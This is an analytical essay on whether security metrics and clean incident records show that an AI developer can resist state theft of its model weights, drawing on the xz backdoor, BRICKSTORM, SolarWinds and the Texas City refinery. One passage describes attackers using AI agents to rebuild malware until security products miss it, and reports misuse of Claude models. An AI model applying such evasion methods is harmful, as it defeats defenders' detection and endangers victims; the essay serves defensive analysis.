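*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, reconstructs how an attacker took over the xz project. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless contribution, followed by many more. During 2022, other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the volunteer who maintained xz to share control. By the end of that year, Jia Tan could change the code directly. On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan published an official release with a hidden backdoor, which would have let the attacker run commands on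 many Linux machines without logging in.

Debian, a widely used version of Linux, added the release to its development edition within two days. Test editions of Fedora, another version, also included it. Machines with the backdoor would have counted as fully up to date on a patching metric. A company that waited three months before each update would never have installed the release, because the backdoor was discovered in less than five weeks.

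Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, made that discovery without any security metric, after noticing that remote logins to his test systems were using too much processing power. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) measured about 0.8 seconds for a login attempt with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. He warned the public on 29 March, when the bad versions had spread mostly to pre-release systems. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, credit the discovery partly to luck. They analysed the project's code changes, messages and other records, and found that much of the attacker's work had appeared to benefit the project.

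An earlier sign came on 4 March, when a tool that checks programs for memory errors began reporting faults in the part of xz that contained the backdoor. Jia Tan published a supposed fix, and the faults passed for an ordinary bug. A company that used xz could have had a perfect record on patching, passwords, phishing tests and audits throughout. Reducing the amount of outside code in sensitive programs would have helped. Some versions of Linux didn't connect xz to their login software and were safe from this backdoor. In early March, the developers of another Linux component accepted a change that would have cut the connection in other versions.

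Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. BTW Media, a technology news site, cautions that the public record doesn't prove that the online identities all belonged to the same person or organisation. More than two years of patient work would suit a state service, but this is an inference from the method. The case still tests patching metrics fairly, because they would have failed in the same way whoever was responsible.

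Only five of the 352 campaigns in Di Tizio and colleagues' database began with a compromised supplier. The xz backdoor might also have gone unrecorded for a long time if it had not slowed down logins.

### Insiders and physical access

Jia Tan was in effect an insider at a supplier. A state can also recruit one of the target's employees or have one of its own people apply for a job there. Such a person has a valid account, a hardware key and a fully patched laptop. Their presence would not worsen patching time, login coverage, phishing test failures or the external rating, and it would not affect the audit certificates unless an auditor examined that person's access. The number of blocked alerts would rise only if the insider tried something the security software forbids.

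Many routine reports omit the figures most likely to change. One is the number of people who can reach the weights, which affects how many targets a recruiter has. Others are how much data each account reads and how often people request access their jobs don't require. A careful insider can keep even these close to normal by copying only what the job already involves.

Physical attacks include burglary, theft of equipment and interception of signals. They might show up in door alarms, visitor records and counts of missing hardware, but in many companies a separate team tracks these. The usual software metrics would stay normal, though an alert might appear if a machine goes offline or someone connects an unknown device.

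Di Tizio and colleagues list no insiders or burglaries among the known routes of entry, and only one campaign that spread through removable media such as USB drives. Their sources are mostly security companies' reports on hacking, so this is poor evidence that states rarely use such methods. Spies can also attack staff outside the building. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers who broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. The hackers redirected guests' connections to their own servers, which offered malicious software. A guest's employer might learn of such an attack only when the infected device returned to the employer's network, if at all.

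### AI and the gap between criminals and states

Anthropic linked the hotel operation to a Russian-speaking group whose activity matches public descriptions of Midnight Blizzard. The group used AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, to check whether security products detected its malicious software. If a product did, the agents changed and rebuilt the software until it escaped detection. A company's count of blocked files includes only those its security products recognise as malicious, so the count could look good even if the rebuilt software got through.

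The September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people misused Anthropic's Claude models. In several of them, individuals or small groups did work that once suggested a large team:

- A lone French-speaking activist exploited a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, a program for running websites, and broke into at least four sites. From a platform for managing political campaigns, the activist took about 140,000 records.
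- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates set AI to search network equipment for flaws. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a single month.
- Criminals associated with the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.
- A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking platforms turned to AI companies and attacked about 30 of them in four days. The aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt failed.

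The group found about a dozen possible zero-days, nearly as many as the 14 edge-device zero-days Google counted for all of 2025. The numbers aren't equivalent, because Google counted flaws that attackers had used against real victims, while the group still had to confirm its findings. But they suggest that zero-days, a scarce resource of well-funded intelligence services, are becoming easier to produce.

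Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals, and warns investigators that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. The evidence for the general claim is limited. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and could observe only misuse of its own models, so the report can't show how common such attackers are. No one measured what the same people could have done without AI. The cases do show that some very small groups can now run operations against many victims at once.

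This weakens RAND's use of staff numbers as a guide to what an attacker can do. If AI agents do much of the technical work, a ten-person crime syndicate may have the hacking capacity of a larger team without hiring anyone. But AI doesn't give the syndicate the legal power to intercept communications, a network of spies or the access that a state has built up over decades. AI is narrowing the gap with states mainly in attacks through software flaws, passwords and software suppliers, and much less in attacks that rely on insiders or physical break-ins.

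Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026) reports that officials and security specialists believe AI is strengthening both low-level criminals and intelligence agencies. Criminals may therefore gain the capabilities states had a few years ago but still lag behind what states can do now.

A New York Times report of 4 December 2026 prompted that assessment. Citing US officials, the newspaper reported that hackers with ties to China were suspected of using an AI tool, Artex, to break into several US government agencies. The tool can automate attacks and strike many organisations in quick succession, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). China routinely denies such accusations.

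Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reports that the officials were "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers had entered an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information. The officials also thought it likely that hackers had used Artex against the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country consult. *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) also names the Department of Agriculture as a victim and notes that the extent of the breaches and of any theft remains unclear.

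A Chinese engineer released Artex in the summer of 2026 as an open-source tool for organisations to test their own defences. Anyone can download it, so a company that finds traces of Artex on its network can't tell from the tool alone whether the intruder is a criminal or a state.

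## How much should a good score raise confidence against a state?

A state operation can leave a company's security dashboard unchanged, as the intrusion into Microsoft's email largely did. Good scores could still count as evidence if companies that can resist a state have them more often than companies that can't, and the bigger that difference, the stronger the evidence.

### The likelihood ratio

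The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If good dashboards are three times as common among safe companies as among unsafe ones, the ratio for a good dashboard is 3. If the ratio is 1, good dashboards are equally common in both groups, and seeing one is no evidence either way.

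To use the ratio, convert the starting probability into odds and multiply:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A probability of 5%, for example, equals odds of 1 to 19.

All the figures in the following example are invented. Call a company resistant if it has a better than even chance of keeping its weights through a two-year OC5 operation, and suppose that 5% of companies are resistant. A good dashboard is one on which every metric meets its target. Suppose that 95% of resistant companies have a good dashboard, and that 70% of the others do too. Out of 2,000 companies, the numbers would be:

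| | Good dashboard | Bad dashboard | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not resistant | 1,330 | 570 | 1,900 |
| Share that is resistant | 6.7% | 0.9% | 5% |

A good dashboard therefore raises the probability of resistance from 5% to 6.7%, and a bad one cuts it to 0.9%.

The same calculation gives a very different result for ordinary criminals. Suppose half of another 2,000 companies can resist criminals, and good dashboards appear in 90% of those companies and 30% of the rest. Of the 1,200 companies with good dashboards, 900 can resist criminals, so a good dashboard raises the probability of resistance from 50% to 75%, while a bad one lowers it to 12.5%.

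The likelihood ratio of a good dashboard is 3 for criminals and only 1.36 for the state. Most of the gap arises because companies vulnerable to the state are more likely to have good dashboards than companies vulnerable to criminals. A company that criminals can rob usually has visible lapses, such as unpatched servers, but one that only an OC5 operation could rob may have none, because its weak points are an employee whom a spy could recruit or a flaw known only to the attacker.

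### Why bad scores are more informative

In the state example, a good dashboard multiplies the odds of resistance by only 1.36, while a bad one divides them by 6, because 70% of vulnerable companies also have good dashboards. Even if every resistant company had a good dashboard, the ratio could not exceed 1 divided by 0.7, or 1.43, and a good dashboard would raise a 5% probability of resistance to only 7%. The effect of a bad dashboard has no such limit. If resistant companies never had bad dashboards, a single bad one would reduce the probability to zero.

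Changing the starting figure of 5% doesn't affect the conclusion much. If 20% of companies were resistant, a good dashboard would raise the probability that a company is resistant to 25%, and a bad one would lower it to 4%. Raising the probability from 5% to 50% would require passing a test with a likelihood ratio of 19, which no more than about one in 19 vulnerable companies could pass. A target that most of an industry meets is much easier than that.

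Adding more metrics of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because good scores tend to come together. The same competent IT department patches quickly, enforces strong logins and trains staff to spot phishing. If ten metrics with a ratio of 1.36 each were independent, their combined ratio would be about 21, and ten good scores would raise the probability from 5% to 53%. But that calculation assumes that only 3% of vulnerable companies do well on all ten, which is too low if good scores come together. If the ten metrics always moved together, ten good scores would raise the probability only to 6.7%, the same as one good score.

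Bad scores can also mislead. A developer might keep its weights on a separate, closely guarded network and neglect its office laptops, which would worsen its company-wide averages. If 20% of resistant companies had bad dashboards for such reasons, instead of 5%, a bad dashboard would lower the probability that a company is resistant only from 5% to 3.4%. A bad score is most informative when it concerns machines and accounts that an intruder could use to reach the weights.

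### The dispute over basics

Security specialists disagree about how much the basics, such as patching and strong logins, matter against a state. Some think states take the easiest way in, so a company with poor basics has little chance. Others think top intelligence services find or create flaws when there is no easy way in, so good basics won't stop them. In the example, the first view supports the assumption that resistant companies rarely have bad dashboards, and the second supports the assumption that vulnerable companies often have good ones.

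The best-known statement of the first view is *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (Joyce, 2016), a public talk given in January 2016 on the practices that most frustrate intruders. Rob Joyce was then head of Tailored Access Operations, the unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that breaks into foreign networks. He had worked at the agency for more than 25 years, according to Zetter (2016). The conference's organiser, USENIX, lists press coverage of the talk, including a Motherboard headline to the effect that the NSA's chief hacker doesn't need zero-days to get into a network.

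Joyce knew firsthand how a top service works, as few public sources do. But the NSA could choose what to reveal. Schneier, in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, found the talk informative but unsurprising, and said the most important question was why the agency had put Joyce on stage. An agency that wanted to protect its zero-days would have a motive to play them down, but it would also have an honest reason to recommend the basics, since they would help American companies against foreign spies.

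The intrusion into Microsoft's email and most of the campaigns in Di Tizio and colleagues' database support the same conclusion, since the attackers apparently needed no zero-day.

A fuller account of the second view is in the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). The board is a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its 24-member task force spent 18 months studying how military systems could withstand cyberattacks, and it sorted attackers into six tiers:

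| Tier | Attackers | Source of the flaws they use | Board's view of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People who use others' malicious code | Known flaws | Good practice can stop them |
| II | More experienced people who write their own tools | Known flaws | Good practice can stop them |
| III | Skilled thieves who sell what they steal | New flaws they discover | Fixing known flaws isn't enough |
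| IV | Well-funded criminal or state teams | New flaws they discover | Fixing known flaws isn't enough |
| V | States that tamper with products in design, manufacture or delivery | Flaws they create | Full defence is impossible |
| VI | States that combine hacking with spies and military power, in many operations at once | Flaws they create | Full defence is impossible |

The board put only a few countries, including the United States, China and Russia, in the top two tiers, and said they can spend billions of dollars and years creating flaws. A top-tier state attacker in RAND's sense belongs in those tiers. Patching time and phishing tests mainly measure defences against the methods of the bottom two tiers.

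As an example from the top tiers, the board described a Soviet operation that the Americans called Project Gunman. Sixteen modified IBM typewriters reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad between 1976 and 1984. Soviet engineers had replaced a metal bar in each with an identical-looking one that transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The Americans expected hidden microphones, which the Soviets had used for years, and learned of the typewriters only through a tip from an allied service. Even then, about 25 NSA engineers working six days a week needed X-rays to find the change, and at first they debated whether IBM had made it. An accurate count of the microphones found in the embassy would not have revealed this danger.

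The board also agreed with much of the first view. It wrote that top-tier attackers use the least advanced methods that will work, and hide among the many lesser attacks to avoid exposing their best techniques. The US military's red teams (its own test attackers) invariably got into its networks with Tier I and II methods, so a foreign state would hardly have needed anything better.

A simple example with invented prices shows how both views can be true. Imagine three ways into a company: an old password that costs $5,000 to find, a set of zero-days that costs $2 million, and tampered hardware that costs $50 million. Every attacker chooses the cheapest way that works. Using the budgets in RAND's categories:

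- If all three ways are open, even a lone professional with $10,000 can get in, and a state would use the password too.
- If the company removes the password, a crime syndicate with $1 million can no longer get in, but a standard state operation with $10 million can.
- If the company also closes off the zero-days, only an OC5 operation with up to $1 billion can still get in.

If most companies leave the password in place, most recorded state intrusions will involve passwords, even if the states could have used the other two routes. RAND describes its attacker categories as thresholds on a continuum. Better basic security similarly stops more attackers as it raises the price of an attack, but it doesn't protect against an OC5 operation until that price exceeds what a state will pay. If AI makes zero-days cheaper to find, removing the password achieves less because the price of attacking without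 it falls.

The two sides still disagree about what a state does when cheaper methods stop working. Those who stress the basics can argue that it will often give up or choose another target. The Defense Science Board accepted that Tier VI methods are expensive, even if they could get into almost any target given enough time. But OC5 operations are by definition the few to which a state gives top priority. High costs may make such an operation less likely without much improving a developer's chance of surviving it.

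There is also disagreement about whether good basic security makes a state's intrusions easier to detect. It reduces the number of ordinary intrusions, which leaves a state with less activity to hide in and may force it to use methods that look unusual. But the Gunman typewriters went unnoticed for years in buildings where the Americans were already looking for bugs. Public records can't show which outcome is more common because they include only detected operations.

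In the invented example, someone who believes that good basics stop many top state operations might assume that only 40% of vulnerable companies have good dashboards. A good dashboard would then raise the probability of resistance from 5% to 11%. If a pessimist assumed 90% instead, the probability would rise only to 5.3%. Under either assumption, at least about nine in ten companies with good dashboards would still lose their weights to a determined OC5 operation more often than not.

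The board's task force had also looked for metrics in business, universities and government that could directly determine or predict a system's security, and found none. Later research has linked patching and exposure to ordinary breaches, so that finding is partly out of date for attacks by criminals. Even without such a metric, the board wanted the military to track measures such as the time to patch a system. It placed these "hygiene" measures in its plan against low- and mid-tier attackers. For the top tiers, it relied on deterrence and on intelligence about the attackers.

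### The Texas City refinery

An accident at a Texas oil refinery shows what can happen when managers use a measure of common, minor harm to judge the risk of a rare disaster. On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured another 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigated and published its report in 2007. At its urging, BP also set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), often called the Baker Panel after its chair, former Secretary of State James Baker.

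Both reports distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents such as falls and vehicle crashes, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment, because a failure can cause an explosion. BP judged both mainly by its injury rate, the number of recorded injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked.

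In July 2004, the refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate to BP's head of refining. Other figures were getting worse:

| Texas City refinery | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks and other losses of containment | 399 | 607 |
| Process safety tasks closed (target: 90%) | 95% | 79% |

BP executives considered intervening further at Texas City but didn't, according to a company vice-president, because injury rates had improved. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the plant's manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

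The Baker Panel found that injury rates did not predict process safety at any of BP's five US refineries, and that relying on them had created false confidence. Training in safe lifting reduces back injuries but doesn't stop pipes from corroding. Explosions are also so rare that they hardly affect the injury rate in a normal year. A low injury rate was about as probable at a refinery in danger of exploding as at a safe one, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

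After three accidents at BP's complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, British regulators had already criticised the company for drawing conclusions about major hazards from injury figures. BP acknowledged then that such figures could give a false sense of security.

The level gauge on the tower that overflowed failed in a similar way. It covered only the bottom of the 170-foot tower. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet. The CSB found that the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the start-ups of the previous five years. The gauge gave operators a precise reading but could not measure the condition that mattered most, much as a patching metric can't measure exposure to a secret flaw.

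Texas City is one case, and investigators studied it because it ended in disaster. They didn't sample refineries with low injury rates to see how many exploded, so their evidence doesn't give a likelihood ratio. The reports make a good case that injury rates and explosions have different causes, and that is the part of the argument that applies to security.

The comparison with the refinery fails in an important way, because an attacker acts deliberately. The explosion required a closed valve, a misleading gauge, an alarm that didn't sound and occupied trailers nearby, all on the same day. An attacker can look for weaknesses, wait until several are present and create those that are missing. A state can also learn which defences a company measures and try a route that the company doesn't measure.

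Warning signs differ for the same reason. Corroded pipes leak whether or not anyone is watching, and BP could count 607 incidents in a year, but a spy tries to hide the equivalent signs. The explosion also showed that BP's confidence had been misplaced, whereas a company whose weights are stolen may never find out. Security metrics may therefore be weaker evidence that a company can resist a state than even good process safety metrics are that a plant will not explode.

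### When a metric becomes a target

Rewarding people for a metric can make it less informative. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It happens because people can often raise a score more easily in other ways than by improving what it is supposed to measure.

For a security example, again with invented numbers, suppose a company has 980 laptops and 20 servers that handle its model weights. At first, the IT department installs critical fixes within two weeks on 90% of each, or 882 laptops and 18 servers. Management then sets a target of 95% and ties bonuses to it. Patching a laptop takes a few minutes, but patching a server interrupts important work, so the department patches all 980 laptops on time and leaves the servers for later. The score rises from 90% to 98%,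 while the number of servers patched on time falls from 18 to zero.

Nobody in this example lied, and the laptops are safer. The score was once a fair guide to the state of the servers because the department treated all machines alike. The target led the department to stop treating them alike, so the score is no longer a fair guide to the servers.

When a metric becomes a target, its likelihood ratio falls mainly because more vulnerable companies score well. In the earlier example about criminals, 90% of resistant companies and 30% of vulnerable ones had good dashboards. If customers and insurers start to demand good dashboards, those shares might rise to 95% and 70%. The likelihood ratio would then fall from 3 to 1.36, and a good dashboard would raise the probability that a company resists criminals from 50% to only 58%, instead of 75%.

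The process safety manager at BP's Texas City refinery said that the share of safety tasks completed had fallen since BP removed that measure from the bonus formula in 2003. The bonus had evidently affected how many tasks staff marked as complete. It is less clear whether the bonus had made the plant safer, because the CSB found that staff often ticked off safety steps they had not carried out.

Pressure can also lead people to report fewer problems. The 2005 business plan for BP's Texas City refinery warned that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". From 2000 to 2005, the refinery reported 14 major incidents but only five "high potential" incidents, which could probably have become major. The Baker Panel would have expected far more near misses than major incidents, and concluded that BP was failing to detect or report many near misses.

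The same pressure can distort a count of known security incidents. If a security chief's bonus depends on a low count, analysts have a reason to classify a strange login as a user's mistake and to stop investigating early. Ransomware attacks would still be counted, but the faint and ambiguous cases are the most likely to be left out, and those may be the only visible traces of a state attacker.

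## Is a record without known incidents evidence of safety?

A developer that knows of no theft of its model weights may have strong defences, but it may also have attracted no serious attacker or failed to notice a theft. How strongly the lack of known thefts indicates safety depends on how often states try to steal the weights and how often victims detect successful thefts.

### Four explanations of a clean record

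Suppose nobody outside a company has heard of any theft of its weights in the past year. There are four possible explanations:

- No attempt: no top-tier state tried to steal the weights.
- Failed attempt: a state tried and didn't get them, perhaps without anyone at the company noticing.
- Undiscovered theft: a state copied the weights and the company doesn't know.
- Undisclosed theft: the company found out and kept quiet.

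Strong defences directly explain a lack of known thefts only if a state tried to steal the model and failed. They might also discourage a state from trying, but a state may hold off because it has little use for the model or already has a copy.

When an organization doesn't disclose a theft, its clean record misleads customers, regulators and the public, but not the managers who know about the theft. Undisclosed thefts may be common, since RAND's experts knew of many state attacks that had never become public.

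A company may find an intruder but be unable to tell what the intruder copied. It can then truthfully say it has no evidence of theft, and its count of known thefts stays at zero.

### How much a clean year counts

From the company's own point of view, three probabilities determine how likely a clean year is. Let *a* be the probability that a top-tier state attempts a theft during the year, and *s* the probability that the attempt succeeds, which is 1 minus the company's resistance. Let *d* be the detection probability, here the chance that the company has learned of a successful theft by the time it reports on the year. A known theft requires an attempt, a success and a discovery, so

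P(no known theft) = 1 − a × s × d

As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 1,000 resistant companies, where an attempted theft succeeds 10% of the time, and 1,000 vulnerable ones, where it succeeds 90% of the time. A state attacks half of the companies in each group (*a* = 0.5), and victims discover a fifth of the thefts (*d* = 0.2).

| | Resistant companies | Vulnerable companies |
|---|---|---|
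| No attempt | 500 | 500 |
| Failed attempt | 450 | 50 |
| Undiscovered theft | 40 | 360 |
| Discovered theft | 10 | 90 |
| Companies with a clean year | 990 | 910 |

A resistant company has a 99% chance of a clean year and a vulnerable one has a 91% chance, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.09 (0.99/0.91). If 5% of companies were resistant, a clean year would raise the probability that a company is resistant from 5% to 5.4%. About 40% of the vulnerable companies with clean records have already had their weights stolen.

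Suppose instead that a state attacks every company (*a* = 1) and that victims discover 90% of the thefts (*d* = 0.9). A resistant company then has a 91% chance of a clean year, and a vulnerable one has a 19% chance. The ratio is 4.8, so a clean year raises the probability of resistance from 5% to 20%. The companies' defences haven't changed, but a clean record is much better evidence than before because every company is attacked and most thefts are discovered.

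The ratio cannot exceed 1 / (1 − *a* × *d*), even if one group stops every attempt and the other stops none. With *a* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, that limit is 1.11. A company that wants its clean record to be stronger evidence than this has to show that a state probably did attack, or that it would probably have discovered a theft.

A record without known incidents is even weaker evidence for outsiders, because they learn only of the thefts that a company discloses. If companies disclose half of the thefts they discover, the ratio for outsiders falls from 4.8 to 1.6 in the favourable example and from 1.09 to 1.04 in the unfavourable one.

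### Absence of evidence

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that when evidence is a matter of probability, absence of evidence usually is evidence of absence, contrary to the common saying. If bears tend to leave tracks, checking the snow around a cabin and finding none makes it less likely that a bear has visited. The same reasoning applies to thefts of model weights if they tend to leave traces.

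A lack of known incidents is evidence of safety only if someone looked for them. A person who stays inside the cabin sees no tracks whether or not a bear has come, so seeing none is no evidence that the bear stayed away. Stephens also imagines a friend at the cabin who likes to cover up bear tracks. Smooth snow is then equally likely with or without a bear, so even a careful search provides no evidence either way. An intruder who deletes the records of a visit has the same effect, except that a company may not know whether it has such an intruder.

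*Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (Sober, 2009) considers how weak such evidence can be even when someone has looked. If two species share an ancestor, animals intermediate between them probably once lived. Failing to find their fossils is some evidence against a shared ancestor, but very little, because few animals leave fossils and people have found only a small fraction of those. The search was likely to fail either way, just as a clean year is likely either way in the example where victims discover a fifth of the thefts.

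Sober also discusses a fishing example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone casts a net and catches only large fish, but small fish can swim through the holes, so the catch doesn't show whether the lake has any. A company whose known intruders are all criminals may be in the same position, because even a poor monitoring system detects ransomware gangs, while a careful spy may go undetected.

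Researchers in some fields treat missing evidence as evidence of absence even when they had little chance of finding any. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* defends this practice in the study of the Earth's distant past, on the grounds that it gives researchers a framework for investigating related hypotheses. A security team could use a clean record in the same way, by asking which machine would have recorded a theft and whether anyone still has those records. The clean record is a good reason to investigate, but the company shouldn't become more confident in its security until it has the answers.

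### How long intruders stay hidden

The best available figures on detection measure dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and the intruder's discovery. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median dwell time in its 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities and are therefore a kind of insider.

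These delays limit what a company can know about the year that has just ended. Suppose that intrusions begin at a steady rate through the year and that each takes exactly 122 days to discover. On 31 December, a third of that year's intrusions would still be undiscovered. If each took 393 days, the company would have discovered none of them by that date and 92% by the end of the following year.

A clean record for a particular year therefore becomes better evidence as time passes, because there has been more time to discover intrusions. But the logs that investigators need, which automatically record activity on an organisation's machines, may be deleted in the meantime. Mandiant warns that many organisations keep them for only 90 days. A company that finds a year-old intrusion may no longer be able to tell how it began or what the intruder took.

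Dwell time covers only intrusions that someone found, so it doesn't measure the probability of detection. Suppose spies break into 100 companies, and 40 find the intruder after 122 days while the other 60 never do. The reported median would be 122 days, and it would be the same if 99 companies or only one had found the intruder after that time. Dwell time presumably leaves out a larger share of intrusions by top-tier states than by other attackers.

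Better detection can make dwell time look worse. If a company finds five intrusions that lasted 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 days, its median is 30. If a more thorough search then finds three older ones that lasted 300, 400 and 500 days, the median rises to 45. Mandiant's overall figure rose from 11 to 14 days, which may partly reflect such discoveries, since the firm attributes the rise largely to long-running espionage and the North Korean workers.

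Victims also often learn of an intrusion from someone else. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the organisation found the first evidence itself 52% of the time, an outside party informed it 34% of the time, and the attackers did so 14% of the time. In ransomware cases, where attackers must reveal themselves to demand payment, the attackers' share was 44%. Excluding all cases that attackers announced, outside parties informed the victim in about 40% of the remainder.

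It is unclear how well these figures apply to model weights. A company is more likely to notice the transfer of such large files than the theft of a few emails. But outsiders may have less to notice afterwards, because criminals sell or publish stolen customer data, whereas a state that steals weights can run the model on its own computers and has good reason to keep the theft secret. If outside warnings are rarer for weights, a developer depends more on its own monitoring than the typical company in Mandiant's sample does.

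### BRICKSTORM

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that lets an intruder return to a network at will. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) describe its use against American law firms, software providers and other technology companies. They attribute the campaign to a group with suspected links to China. The intruders remained undetected for 393 days on average.

The intruders stayed undetected partly by installing BRICKSTORM on network appliances, which usually lack monitoring software. Companies often leave these devices off their equipment lists and don't collect the devices' logs centrally. The intruders then used valid passwords to move to other systems. In several cases, they logged in to a company's internal code store through its ordinary web page and downloaded whole collections of code.

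The intruders also bypassed the monitoring on well-protected servers. Many companies run their servers as virtual machines, which are simulated computers that an administrator can copy like files. In at least two cases, the intruders copied an important virtual machine and took what they wanted from the copy without switching it on, so the security software inside it never ran and could not raise an alarm. They generally deleted the copies soon afterwards.

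In several cases, the backdoor had already been removed from the victim's live systems, and investigators found it only in old backups. In another case, the intruders installed a new copy after the victim had begun investigating, and set it to stay silent until a date months later. A company that checked its network during those months could easily have concluded that the intruders were gone.

In many of the investigations, the intrusion had lasted longer than the company kept its logs, so Yoder and colleagues could not determine how it began. Some companies did find the backdoor, but only because they had kept old backups and could scan them with rules that Mandiant had developed to recognise it.

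The known cases are probably incomplete. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reported in September 2025 that Google expected companies might keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two more years. Some companies that believed they had no incidents in 2024 may therefore find that they did.

### Volt Typhoon, SolarWinds and Microsoft's cloud

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, broke into American energy, water, transport and communications networks. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI warned that the group had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. It mostly used valid accounts and tools already present on the machines, so its activity resembled that of ordinary administrators. A victim could have reported no known incidents for five years while the group had access to its network.

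The SolarWinds operation shows that many organisations can miss the same intrusion. Russia's SVR, the intelligence service that later stole emails from Microsoft, put a backdoor into updates for a network management program made by SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, which SolarWinds began to release in March 2020. The SVR then chose a much smaller number for further intrusion, including about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

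Thousands of organisations had the SolarWinds backdoor, and none of them made the operation public until December 2020, when the security company FireEye discovered it while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools. For about nine months, these organisations' clean records offered almost no independent support for one another, because they had all missed the same backdoor.

In 2023, hackers linked to China stole email from US officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, through Microsoft's cloud email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major security failures, reported in 2024 that the hackers had obtained a secret key Microsoft used to sign digital passes to the service. The key let them make their own passes and enter accounts without a password.

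Microsoft learned of the theft from a customer, the State Department, which noticed unusual access to its mailboxes in June 2023. The department had paid for more detailed logs and written its own rule to flag such access. Without those logs, the theft might have continued for much longer. Microsoft's investigation didn't establish how the hackers had obtained the key.

These cases became known because somebody eventually found them, and they are famous partly because they went unnoticed for so long or affected so many people, so they can't be used to estimate the average probability of detection. But they show that detection can fail for months or years, even in organisations with large security budgets, and that it can depend on a single log or an alert customer.

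### Why many clean years may add little

Ten clean years would be stronger evidence of safety than one if the years were independent. In the example with *a* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, one clean year has a likelihood ratio of 1.09, so ten independent clean years would have a ratio of 1.09 to the tenth power, or about 2.3.

But the years are rarely independent, because a company that can't detect a certain kind of theft this year probably couldn't last year either. Suppose that a fifth of companies have monitoring that would catch any theft of weights, and the others have a blind spot that hides every theft. On average, victims still discover 20% of thefts. The probability of *n* clean years is now

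0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − a × s)ⁿ

Companies with the blind spot always have clean records, which accounts for the 0.8 in the formula. The others have clean records only if no theft succeeds in any year. Over ten years, the formula gives a resistant company a 92% chance of a clean record and a vulnerable one an 80% chance. The ratio between these chances is 1.15 instead of 2.3.

Waiting longer doesn't help, because the ratio peaks at 1.18 after five years and then declines towards 1. A resistant company that loses its weights in 10% of attempts will probably lose them within several decades, so a clean record that long mainly suggests that the company has a blind spot. If 95% of companies are vulnerable, ten years without a known incident raise the probability of a blind spot from 80% to 99%.

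Attempts are also correlated from year to year. A state with no interest in a developer's models one year may have had none the next, in which case it didn't test the developer's defences in either year.

### The rule of three

Medicine has a simple rule for judging a record with no bad events. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" in a 1983 paper with the title *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

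The rule comes from the chance of never seeing an event in *n* trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the event has probability *p* in each trial. The largest *p* that keeps this chance at or above 5% is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule for more than 30 trials. They wanted to remind surgeons that a record of no deaths or complications does not mean the risk is zero.

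*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An older dye for medical imaging causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. Doctors give a new dye to 167 patients and none has a reaction. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the risk of the old dye.

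Applying the rule to model weights requires a count of trials. For resistance to a top-tier state, a trial is a full attempt by such a state. A company may block a million malicious emails a year, but those emails test its defence against mass phishing and should not be counted. OC5 operations are so rare that one company is unlikely to face many.

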